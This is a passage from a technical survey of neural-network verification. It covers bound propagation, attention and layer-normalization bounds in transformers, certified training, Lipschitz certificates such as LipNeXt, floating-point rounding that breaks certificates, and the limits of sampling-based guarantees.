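$$r\sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j| \;\approx\; r\,n\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \;=\; r\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} \;\approx\; 51\,r.$$

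For a single layer, the interval bound on each unit is exact, because each input change can take the same sign as its weight. But different units generally need different input changes, and the next layer's intervals are computed as if all 4,096 units could reach their extremes together.

The true range after several layers depends on the product of their matrices. Each entry of the product of two such matrices is a sum of $n$ terms with variance $1/n^2$, so its variance is again $1/n$. The entries therefore stay about the same size however many layers are multiplied, and an output can still move by only about 51 times the input radius. After ten layers the interval radius is $51^{10}$ times the input radius, which is too large by a factor of $51^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

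If the input changes were independent and random instead of worst-case, they would mostly cancel, and an output would typically move by about $r$ rather than $51r$. Methods that estimate without proving use such averages, but a proof cannot because it must cover the worst case. This also weakens proofs about small transformers, which must allow for the worst alignment of whatever noise their explanation leaves out.

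Bounds based on Lipschitz constants depend less on width. Each of these random layers stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of at most about 2, so multiplying the constants of ten layers gives 1,024. According to random-matrix theory, the product of the ten layers stretches distances by a factor of at most about 5.3, so this bound is nearly 200 times too high. Orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances, would avoid this looseness, and some networks are trained to have them.

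### Where linear bounds lose tightness

Linear bound propagation works backward from the output and multiplies the matrices together before taking absolute values, so it gives the exact range for the ten linear layers. It loses tightness only at the nonlinearities.

Even at a single ReLU layer, relaxing the units separately can loosen the bound a lot. The earlier comparison with the semidefinite relaxation showed that, for a random layer, it does so by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Suppose 4,096 inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ pass through one random layer of the kind above, with no biases, then through ReLUs, and then into one output with weights of the same scale. When all the inputs are zero, each upper line has height $25.5\epsilon$. The positive output weights add up to about 25.5, so the bound on the output is at least about $652\epsilon$, whatever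 slopes the method chooses for the lower lines. Interval arithmetic gives $1{,}304\epsilon$, only twice as much.

The true maximum is at most about $128\epsilon$, because the input vector has length at most $64\epsilon$, the random layer at most doubles it, and the later steps do not increase it. The linear bound is therefore at least five times too high after one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the loose bounds on one layer determine the upper lines for the next. The example is extreme because every unit is unstable. A small input set around a real image leaves many units stable, and those add no error.

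*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) studies how the error grows with depth. It replaces every ReLU with its upper line, which makes the whole network linear, and measures how far that network's output is from the original's. It proves that the difference grows exponentially with depth if every weight, multiplied by the slope of its line, has size at least 1. Weights in wide networks are usually far smaller (about 1/64 in the example above), so the paper's measurements matter more than its theorem. In tests on 30 random networks of increasing depth, the error grew exponentially. On networks trained to classify digits and clothing, it grew in proportion to the radius of the input set.

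They also measured how often the relaxed network chose a different class from the real one. This probability rose in a sharp step as the input set grew, and it approached 1 when the set covered half of the input space. Since Papamichail and colleagues take their upper lines from interval bounds, some of the growth with depth comes from the intervals and not from the lines. (They call these relaxations "complete, but unsound", using the two terms the opposite way round from most of the field.)

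### Bounding attention one operation at a time

Transformers add operations that are not piecewise linear. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. An attention head computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_j$ of token $j$ is the inner product of its key with the query of the token being processed, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

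$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Between these steps, layer normalization subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

The score contains products of two numbers that can both vary. If $q$ lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$, then $(q - q^L)(k^U - k)$ is never negative. Multiplying this out gives a plane that lies above the product, and $(q^U - q)(k - k^L)$ gives a second one. For ranges from −1 to 1, the two planes are

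$$qk \le 1 + q - k \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le 1 - q + k.$$

The established transformer verifier of Shi and colleagues (2020) always uses the first plane. The resulting bound can be very loose when $q$ and $k$ depend on the same input. If $k = -q$, the product is never positive, but each plane alone gives an upper bound of 3, while interval arithmetic and the average of the two planes both give 1.

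In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) find such mixtures automatically. They write the smaller of the two planes $A$ and $B$ as $A - \mathrm{relu}(A - B)$, then replace the ReLU with a lower line of slope $\alpha$, which gives the mixture $(1-\alpha)A + \alpha B$. This mixture is valid for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, so the verifier can tune the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does.

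A comparison of this method with the 2020 verifier used sentiment classifiers and let one word's embedding vary. The certified radii were about the same with one layer, but with six layers this method's were up to 3.6 times as large, because a tighter bound in one layer also tightens the bounds in all later layers. The standard models in these tests use a simplified normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation.

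Bounding each softmax weight separately ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three keys have values 3, 1 and 0, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Any one weight can reach 0.79, so separate bounds allow an output of $0.79 \times 3 + 0.79 \times 1$, or about 3.15, even though a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value, 3.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve this problem exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. Raising a score increases the output if that key's value is above the current output, and decreases it if the value is below. At the maximum, the keys with the highest values therefore have their highest allowed scores, and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the $K$ keys by value, we only need to check $K + 1$ cutoffs between the two groups. In the example, the maximum is 2.47, with only the first score raised. They also prove that no sound method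 can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone.

On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, their method raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. On all ten digits, with changes of up to 0.02, it raised the share only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

In a test on synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with four keys to zero with 32, mostly because the longer problems were much closer to having real counterexamples, rather than because the bounds were looser. Between four keys and 128, the margin left by the best attack shrank from about 0.25 to 0.01, while the average gap between the certified bound and that attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

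Layer normalization can make bounds very loose because it divides by a quantity whose lower bound may be close to zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that interval propagation through layer normalization produced ranges about $10^{15}$ wide in BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model with 4.4 million parameters. A simple identity prevents such wide ranges. The normalized entries of a vector of length $d$ have mean 0, and their squares add up to at most $d$, so none can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size. This limit is 27.7 for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and vectors of length 768, which is still loose because the entries typically have size about 1.

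### Where attention is hard

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) asks which part of an attention head makes exact verification difficult. The input set lets each token's vector vary, and the goal is to bound a fixed linear function of the head's output.

The softmax turns out not to be the obstacle. If the query is fixed, one can compute the worst case exactly in polynomial time. Let $h_j$ be the contribution of key $j$'s value to the quantity of interest. The quantity can exceed a number $\lambda$ only if some input makes

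$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$$

positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately and add them up. A one-dimensional search then finds the $\lambda$ at which the total is zero, and that is the worst case.

When the query varies too, each score contains a product of two unknown vectors. If every coordinate has its own interval, choosing the best signs for both vectors can encode the maximum cut problem. Ataei proves that computing the exact worst case is then NP-hard, even with two tokens and fixed values. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the head's output range, even on heads whose score varies by between 1.12 and 2.

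Estimating the largest possible score is also hard. Ataei points out that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method has a better worst-case guarantee than the semidefinite relaxation, unless P equals NP. The relaxation's estimate can be too high by a factor of up to Grothendieck's constant, which is between 1.676 and 1.783. These results apply to boxes, whose corners correspond to cuts, and the difficulty of the general problem over balls is still open.

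### What separate treatment loses

One can compare methods on small input sets by how fast the gap shrinks with the radius. Halving the radius roughly halves the range of the head's output. If the gap also halves, the bound stays too high by the same fraction of that range. A second-order method cuts the gap to a quarter, so its bound becomes nearly exact relative to that range as the set shrinks.

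Ataei shows that methods which relax operations separately bound the second-order terms very loosely. Consider the function $\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2$ on a ball of radius $\rho$. Its maximum is $\rho^2$, because the coordinates share one limit on their total size. A method that bounds each square separately lets every $\delta_i$ range from $-\rho$ to $\rho$. Any line above $\delta_i^2$ on that range, whatever its slope, has height at least $\rho^2$ at the midpoint, because it is at least that high at both ends. All $d$ midpoints occur at the same input, $\delta = 0$, so the bound is at least $d\rho^2$. For the variance inside layer normalization, the same effect loosens the bound by a factor of $d - 1$, which is 767 in GPT-2 small.

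The alternative is a semidefinite relaxation of the whole head. Its matrix includes both the token movements and the attention weights, so the relaxation can capture how they depend on each other. It represents the lower side of each exponential exactly and bounds the upper side with a chord. Ataei proves that the relaxation's gap is second-order and that this order cannot be improved for this relaxation in general.

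The tests cover all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each token vector, after normalization, varies within a ball whose radius is a given percentage of the vector's length. The table shows the median gap for the fifth token in each prompt, with its query also varying, as a percentage of the head's actual output range. The exact worst case is unknown, so the gaps are measured against the best inputs a search found.

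| Radius | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

With a fixed query, the exact worst case is available. The gap between it and the semidefinite bound grew with the square of the radius, as the theorem predicts. CROWN's gap grew at about the same rate but was four to five times as large. The semidefinite bound was tighter than CROWN's on every head, prompt and radius in the comparison.

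The semidefinite program is also slow. It took a median of 22 seconds per head for the cases in the table, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. At the thirteenth token the time rose to 382 seconds, because the matrix gains 193 rows for each extra token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need a matrix with about 193,000 rows for one head at its last position. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much looser its bounds are.

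Small perturbations can redirect attention substantially. At a radius of 1%, the upper bound on the attention weight of the most variable key was typically about 14 times its lower bound. At this radius, most heads were in a range where every method gives loose bounds on synthetic examples.

These certificates cover single attention heads. Ataei studied a whole block, which combines attention with a feed-forward network, by subtracting the block's linear approximation and bounding the nonlinear remainder. Adding up the separate maxima gave a median of 140 times the true second-order term. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, and no one has yet built a version of the semidefinite method that couples the operations within a single block.

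### Certified claims about attention in GPT-2

Researchers who study the internals of language models often describe an attention head by what it attends to on particular inputs. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that such a description holds throughout a small box around the input. One property they check is whether a head's most-attended token stays the same. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to prove that this token's score stays the highest.

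The method represents the input set by variables between −1 and 1 that all tokens share. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, the difference between two scores is exactly a quadratic polynomial in these variables, and adding up the largest possible value of each term gives an upper bound on it. In GPT-2, layer normalization comes before the scores and adds an error term. For later layers, the method approximates everything before the head by a linear function, using derivatives at the original input. It keeps the variables with the largest effects and encloses the rest, along with the approximation error, in a remainder.

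The table gives the share of heads and token positions for which the method proves that the most-attended token stays the same. Every coordinate of every token vector can change by the amount in the second column. The attack column gives the share for which neither random sampling nor a gradient-based search found a change in the most-attended token.

| Model and layer | Perturbation | Certified | Not broken by attack | Certified by CROWN | Texts |
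|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 3 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 3 |

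GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Certifying each eight-token text took about 2,700 seconds, although the certificates reach only the second layer. The method kept 128 of 8,192 possible directions of change and put the others into the remainder, which Zhang and colleagues give as a main reason for the large gap between the certified and attack results. CROWN does badly because it bounds each of the 64 products in an attention score separately and so ignores cancellation between them.

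They also applied the method to the whole GPT-2 small model and certified that the most likely next token would stay the same for 98% of 50 texts at a perturbation of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002.

However, most of these results rest on sampled estimates, so they are not proofs. In every layer after the first, the size of the remainder depends on how much the derivatives change within the box. The method estimates this change from 30 sampled points instead of bounding it. For next-token predictions, it also samples 20 perturbations to estimate how far the scores of unlikely tokens can move, then multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. After attacks broke two certificates, Zhang and colleagues raised the factor from 1.5 to 2, which reduced the certified share at 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

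They argue that the method can still be made sound by replacing the estimate with a rigorous bound, obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. But this bound compounds with depth, as the random layers did. On a four-layer toy transformer, the first three layers have constants of about 20, 9 and 12, which multiply to more than 2,000. The rigorous remainder for the fourth layer was about 125, while the sampled estimate was 0.06. The vectors' entries typically have size about 1, so a remainder of 125 is too large to certify anything useful about them.

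Some of the reported numbers cannot come from a sound method. Another query tests whether a head keeps at least 20% of its attention on a chosen token. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, at a perturbation of 0.005, the method certified this property in 85.4% of cases, but the property survived attacks in only 44.8%. If the cases were the same, attacks broke at least 40% of them despite a certificate. This layer does not use the sampled remainder, so either the certificates or the attack results must contain another error.

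Deriving the certificates for the most-attended token in the first layer requires no sampling. On 60 sentences that repeat a name, Zhang and colleagues used these certificates to compare two heads of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had described as attending to repeated tokens. At a perturbation of 0.0005, they certified this behaviour in all 60 sentences for one head and in only one sentence for the other. The second head showed the behaviour in only 36 of the original sentences, and the failure to certify the other 35 could come from a loose bound rather than the gap in robustness that Zhang and colleagues report.

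### From a small box to all prompts

A box around a token's embedding mostly contains vectors that correspond to no text. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny. The closest pair differs by 0.030 in some coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are about 3 to 7% of the smallest distance. By this measure, each box contains only the original prompt, out of about $7.5 \times 10^{35}$ possible sequences of eight tokens.

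Larger boxes are much harder to certify. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the share of cases in which the most-attended token was certified to stay the same fell from 70.2% at a perturbation of 0.001 to 9.6% at 0.005. At the larger size, the token stayed the same under attack in only 24.6% of cases, so much of the fall reflects real changes in the head's behaviour. But these attacks can use vectors that no typed prompt could produce, so a failure inside a large box may not occur with any real prompt.

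A verifier can sometimes handle lists of words without enclosing them in a box. Ataei shows that if each position in a prompt has its own list of allowed tokens, solving one fixed-query problem for each possible query token gives the exact worst case for a single attention head. With ten options at each of 20 positions, this means solving ten problems instead of checking $10^{20}$ prompts. The method requires the token vectors to vary independently, which they do in the first layer but not in later layers, where each vector depends on other words in the prompt.

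## Networks trained so that a cheap bound is tight

The methods described so far take the network as given and look for a better bound on it. Certified training instead keeps a bound that is quick to compute and changes the network until that bound is tight. In tests by Raghunathan and colleagues, the triangle program was nearly useless except on the network trained for it.

### Training on the interval bound

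Ordinary training lowers a loss that is small when the correct label scores well above the others. Interval training computes the same loss from bounds on the scores. For each training image, interval bound propagation gives a lower bound on the correct label's score across the input set and an upper bound on each wrong label's score. The resulting loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the worst image that an attack found, so a low loss does not rule out a worse image in the set.

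A small change to the two-unit example shows what interval training does to the weights. Let the second unit be $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + w x_2)$, with $w = -1$ at the start. For $w$ between −1 and 0,

$$\text{true maximum} = 3 + w, \qquad \text{interval bound} = 3 - w.$$

Gradient descent on the interval bound raises $w$ towards 0. At $w = 0$, the bound has fallen from 4 to 3 and is exact, because both units reach their maximum at the same input, but the true maximum has risen from 2 to 3. Training on a loose bound can therefore favour networks that are easy to bound over networks that behave better.

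Newer methods reduce this pressure. SABR propagates a smaller box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss. Neither loss is a sound bound, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them after training.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best settings of each method and then certified the networks with α,β-CROWN. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. "Clean" is the share of test images the network labels correctly, and "certified" is the share it provably still labels correctly after any change of up to the radius in each colour value.

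| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 71.4% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals plus linear propagation) | 76.3% | 60.9% | 55.1% | 33.8% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these images correctly. At the larger radius, the newer methods certify no more images than plain intervals do, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at that radius has stalled. The figures are also somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose the settings by performance on the test images. When they used held-out training images instead, every method did worse.

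Certifying these networks takes less time than the usual limits suggest. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the ranking of the best settings and cut the total verification time for the SABR networks at the smaller radius from 1,585 hours to 227.

### Why looser relaxations train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations trained worse networks, even though such relaxations prove more about a finished network. They trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score below reflects how many images a relaxation certifies on an ordinary network, across a range of radii.

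| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified digits, radius 0.3 | Certified CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable units only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval bounds on hidden units | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

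The result for hBox is the most puzzling, because hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network. Certifying the interval-trained weights with hBox could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox, so its worse result must come from how gradient descent behaves on the tighter bound.

One cause is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, suppose a unit $z = \mathrm{relu}(x + w)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, feeds an output $z + 1$. The true minimum of the output is 1 for every $w$ up to 1. When $w \le 0$, CROWN uses the lower line $z \ge 0$, which gives a bound of exactly 1. When $w$ rises just above 0, CROWN switches to $z \ge x + w$, and the bound drops to $w$, which is close to 0. This drop does not show up in the gradient on either side. hBox has similar jumps at the points where a unit becomes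 stable.

The other cause is sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues' term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds are piecewise linear. In CROWN and DeepZ, each upper line has slope $U/(U-L)$, which depends on the weights, and backward substitution multiplies and adds these slopes across units and layers, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For four hidden layers of 100 units, their formula gives a degree of up to about five billion, compared with one for intervals. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

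Intervals train well despite being loose. When Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, the certified share of digits fell to 80%, and widening by 3 reduced it to 45%. The experiments do not separate the effects of jumps and sensitivity. Attempts to remove one problem from a tighter relaxation often made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals.

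Researchers have since settled on different bounds for training and verification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes intervals as the method of choice for training and tighter bounds as preferred for verification. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), intervals are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art training methods.

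### Which functions have exact bounds

Even a perfect optimizer can only find functions that some network can compute. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions can be computed by a ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact for every input box. Their answers for functions of one variable follow.

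| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear propagation | yes | yes | unknown |
| Triangle | yes | yes | unknown |
| Several units jointly | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value shows why intervals fail on convex functions. For $x$ between −1 and 1, writing it as $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ gives an interval upper bound of 2, because intervals let both units output 1 at once. No other way of writing it makes intervals exact on every box. Linear propagation adds the units' linear upper bounds, $\tfrac12(1 + x)$ and $\tfrac12(1 - x)$, and gets exactly 1. Intervals can be exact for monotone functions because these can be built from steps that all rise together and so reach their maximum at the same end of the range.

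With two or more inputs, the limits are much stricter. No relaxation that treats units one at a time can be exact for all functions that are both convex and monotone, and the larger of two numbers, discussed earlier, is already a counterexample. This is surprising because a monotone function on a box always has its maximum at a known corner. Relaxing whole layers jointly removes this limit if the network can be rewritten, and Mao and colleagues suggest designing training methods for such relaxations.

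These results concern exactness, but an earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The networks it constructs grow without limit in width as the error shrinks to zero, so the theorem does not show how to get high accuracy from a network of practical size.

### The Lipschitz certificate

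A different cheap bound uses only how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a network decides between two classes by the sign of one output $f(x)$. Let $K$ be its Lipschitz constant and let $m = |f(x)|$ be the margin at the input $x$. For any other input $x'$,

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; K\,\|x' - x\| \;<\; m \qquad \text{whenever} \qquad \|x' - x\| < \frac{m}{K}.$$

If a two-class network has Lipschitz constant $K$ and its output is a distance $m$ from zero, a perturbation smaller than $m/K$ moves the output by less than $m$, so it cannot flip the output's sign and change the decision. With more than two classes, the same argument gives a radius for the difference between the top score and each other score, and the certified radius is the smallest of these. Once $K$ is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and a few divisions.

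Suppose an alarm sounds when the output of the original two-unit example exceeds 1.5. The output at the origin is 0, so the margin is 1.5. The first layer multiplies every distance by $\sqrt2$, the ReLU never increases distances, and the output layer multiplies them by at most $\sqrt2$. The product of these constants is $K = 2$, and dividing the margin by $K$ gives a certified radius of 0.75. This is the largest possible radius, because the output at $(0.75, 0)$ is exactly 1.5.

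Multiplying layer constants usually gives a loose bound, as it did for the ten random layers earlier, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. The two-unit example avoids this because its first matrix stretches all directions equally. Orthogonal matrices also avoid it because they leave every length unchanged. Each has constant 1, and so does the product of any number of them.

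In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Hu, Zou and colleagues obtained the first robustness certificates that hold with certainty, not just with high probability, on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Modern networks often use residual blocks, which compute $x + g(x)$ for some small network $g$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the usual bound on the block's constant is $1 + K_g$. This bound is tight only if $x$ and $g(x)$ change in the same direction, which is unlikely when vectors have many entries. Their model, LiResNet, makes $g$ linear, so the whole block is one linear map whose constant is easy to estimate closely.

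### LipNeXt

The largest models with Lipschitz certificates come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a vector of numbers called channels. Each of its blocks does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies each position's vector by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of the channels one position up, down, left or right, and undoes the multiplication.
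3. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a constant vector, and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

None of the network's operations can increase the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is known to be at most 1 without further calculation. The network uses shifts in place of convolutions, the usual way for image networks to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

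Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, which an ordinary gradient step does not do. LipNeXt updates a matrix $X$ to $X\exp(A)$, where $A$ is a small matrix with $A^\top = -A$. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal and $X\exp(A)$ is too. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long. Since the steps are small, the optimizer usually uses the first few terms of $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \dots$ instead, and it resets $X$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data. With this shortcut, a model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass on eight H100 processors, while BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz model with 86 million parameters, took 10.5.

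The table gives the ImageNet results. Here the radius is a Euclidean distance, which limits the total change to an image. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
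| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the larger radius, LipNeXt certifies eight percentage points more than LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller. At the smaller radius, it is only half a point ahead of the best BRONet, although LipNeXt did not train on synthetic images. The certified share grows slowly with model size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width, which takes about 16 times as many parameters, raised the certified share at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network deeper than 32 layers added less than a point.

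Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have exceeded 80% clean accuracy for years, so requiring a certificate lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points at the smaller radius and about 40 at the larger one. This loss may not be inherent in the images. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on many standard datasets, a classifier could in principle be correct and robust on every image. They attribute part of the shortfall to the conservative certificates and suggest that robust networks may also need far more capacity.

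LipNeXt has no attention layers. An ordinary attention score multiplies a query by a key, both computed from the input, so doubling the input quadruples the score. As inputs grow, the attention weights can switch more and more abruptly, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several Lipschitz versions of attention and found none competitive with LiResNet. Restricting the inputs can give attention a finite constant, but it may be large, as in the toy transformer discussed earlier. LipNeXt shows that a certificate can scale to two billion parameters in an image classifier designed for certification, but its method does not carry over to the attention layers of today's language models.

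### When rounding breaks the certificate

The Lipschitz argument assumes exact arithmetic. A network run in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether the certificates are conservative enough to absorb such errors, using a certifier that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic.

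Murray found false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers running with 32-bit numbers, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at radii up to 0.009. At the radii used in practice, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search over test images found no false certificates with 32-bit numbers.

An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the sums in the output layer pick up large rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. The altered network still labelled 98.3% of the test images correctly, and the certifier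 still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same change invalidated 370 certificates on CIFAR-10.

The repair is to require a larger margin. With $m$ now the computed margin, $\epsilon$ the radius and $K$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, the new test is

$$m - K\epsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

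The two new terms bound the rounding error at the original input and at every input within the radius. The method calculates them layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by the layer's constant and adding the layer's own rounding error. It also proves that no number grows too large for the format. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier program is separate, unverified code.

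The new test rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. On digits, the share of images both correctly labelled and certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave better error estimates, which raised the CIFAR-10 share to 27.5%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs on any model.

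This matters for large models, which often use 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to 1/256. Murray's certifier rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times that error reaches 1. In bfloat16 this rules out layers with 256 or more inputs, and the largest LipNeXt has 5,792 channels. Running the finished model in 32-bit arithmetic would reduce that value to about 0.0003. Graphics processors often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which also reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. Murray's implementation covers only dense ReLU networks.

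### Whether small perturbations are the right property

The certificates in this section all concern small changes to an image. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A radius of 1 allows about 65,000 of them to change by one brightness level out of 255, and a radius of 36/255 allows about 1,300. These guarantees help against someone who tampers with pixels, but people mostly want other things from a general-purpose model, such as true answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to more complex threats.

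Certifying larger radii would not solve this. If two inputs need different answers and both have a certified radius $r$, they must be at least $2r$ apart. The vectors of BERT-tiny's two closest tokens differ by at most 0.03 in any coordinate, so if the right answer depends on which of those tokens a prompt contains, a correct model cannot have certificates for both prompts that allow changes of more than 0.015 per coordinate. A harmless rewording can replace many words and move their vectors much further, so a single radius cannot include such rewordings and exclude the prompts that need a different answer.

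The objection is weaker against certified training as a technique, because a training loss can use a bound on any specification that the bounding method accepts. For the aircraft advisories and drone controllers discussed earlier, useful specifications cover ranges of distances, speeds and positions. For a general-purpose language model, training has no bound to tighten until someone defines both a set of input vectors that contains the relevant prompts and a mathematical condition on the outputs that rules out the harm.

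## Guarantees obtained by running the model

The methods so far analyse the weights, and they become slower or give looser bounds as networks grow. The methods in this section run the model many times and reason mainly from the results. They need only forward passes, so they work on any model one has the compute to run. Their guarantees are weaker than a proof that the original model has a property for every input, because each one allows some chance of error, covers only some inputs, or applies to a modified model.

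### Sampling, and a model with one secret prompt

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from some distribution, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. A clean test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. With 300 runs the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion runs. Even at that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would average one failure a day.

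Sampling bounds an average over a distribution with 95% confidence, rather than establishing with certainty that the claim holds for every input.

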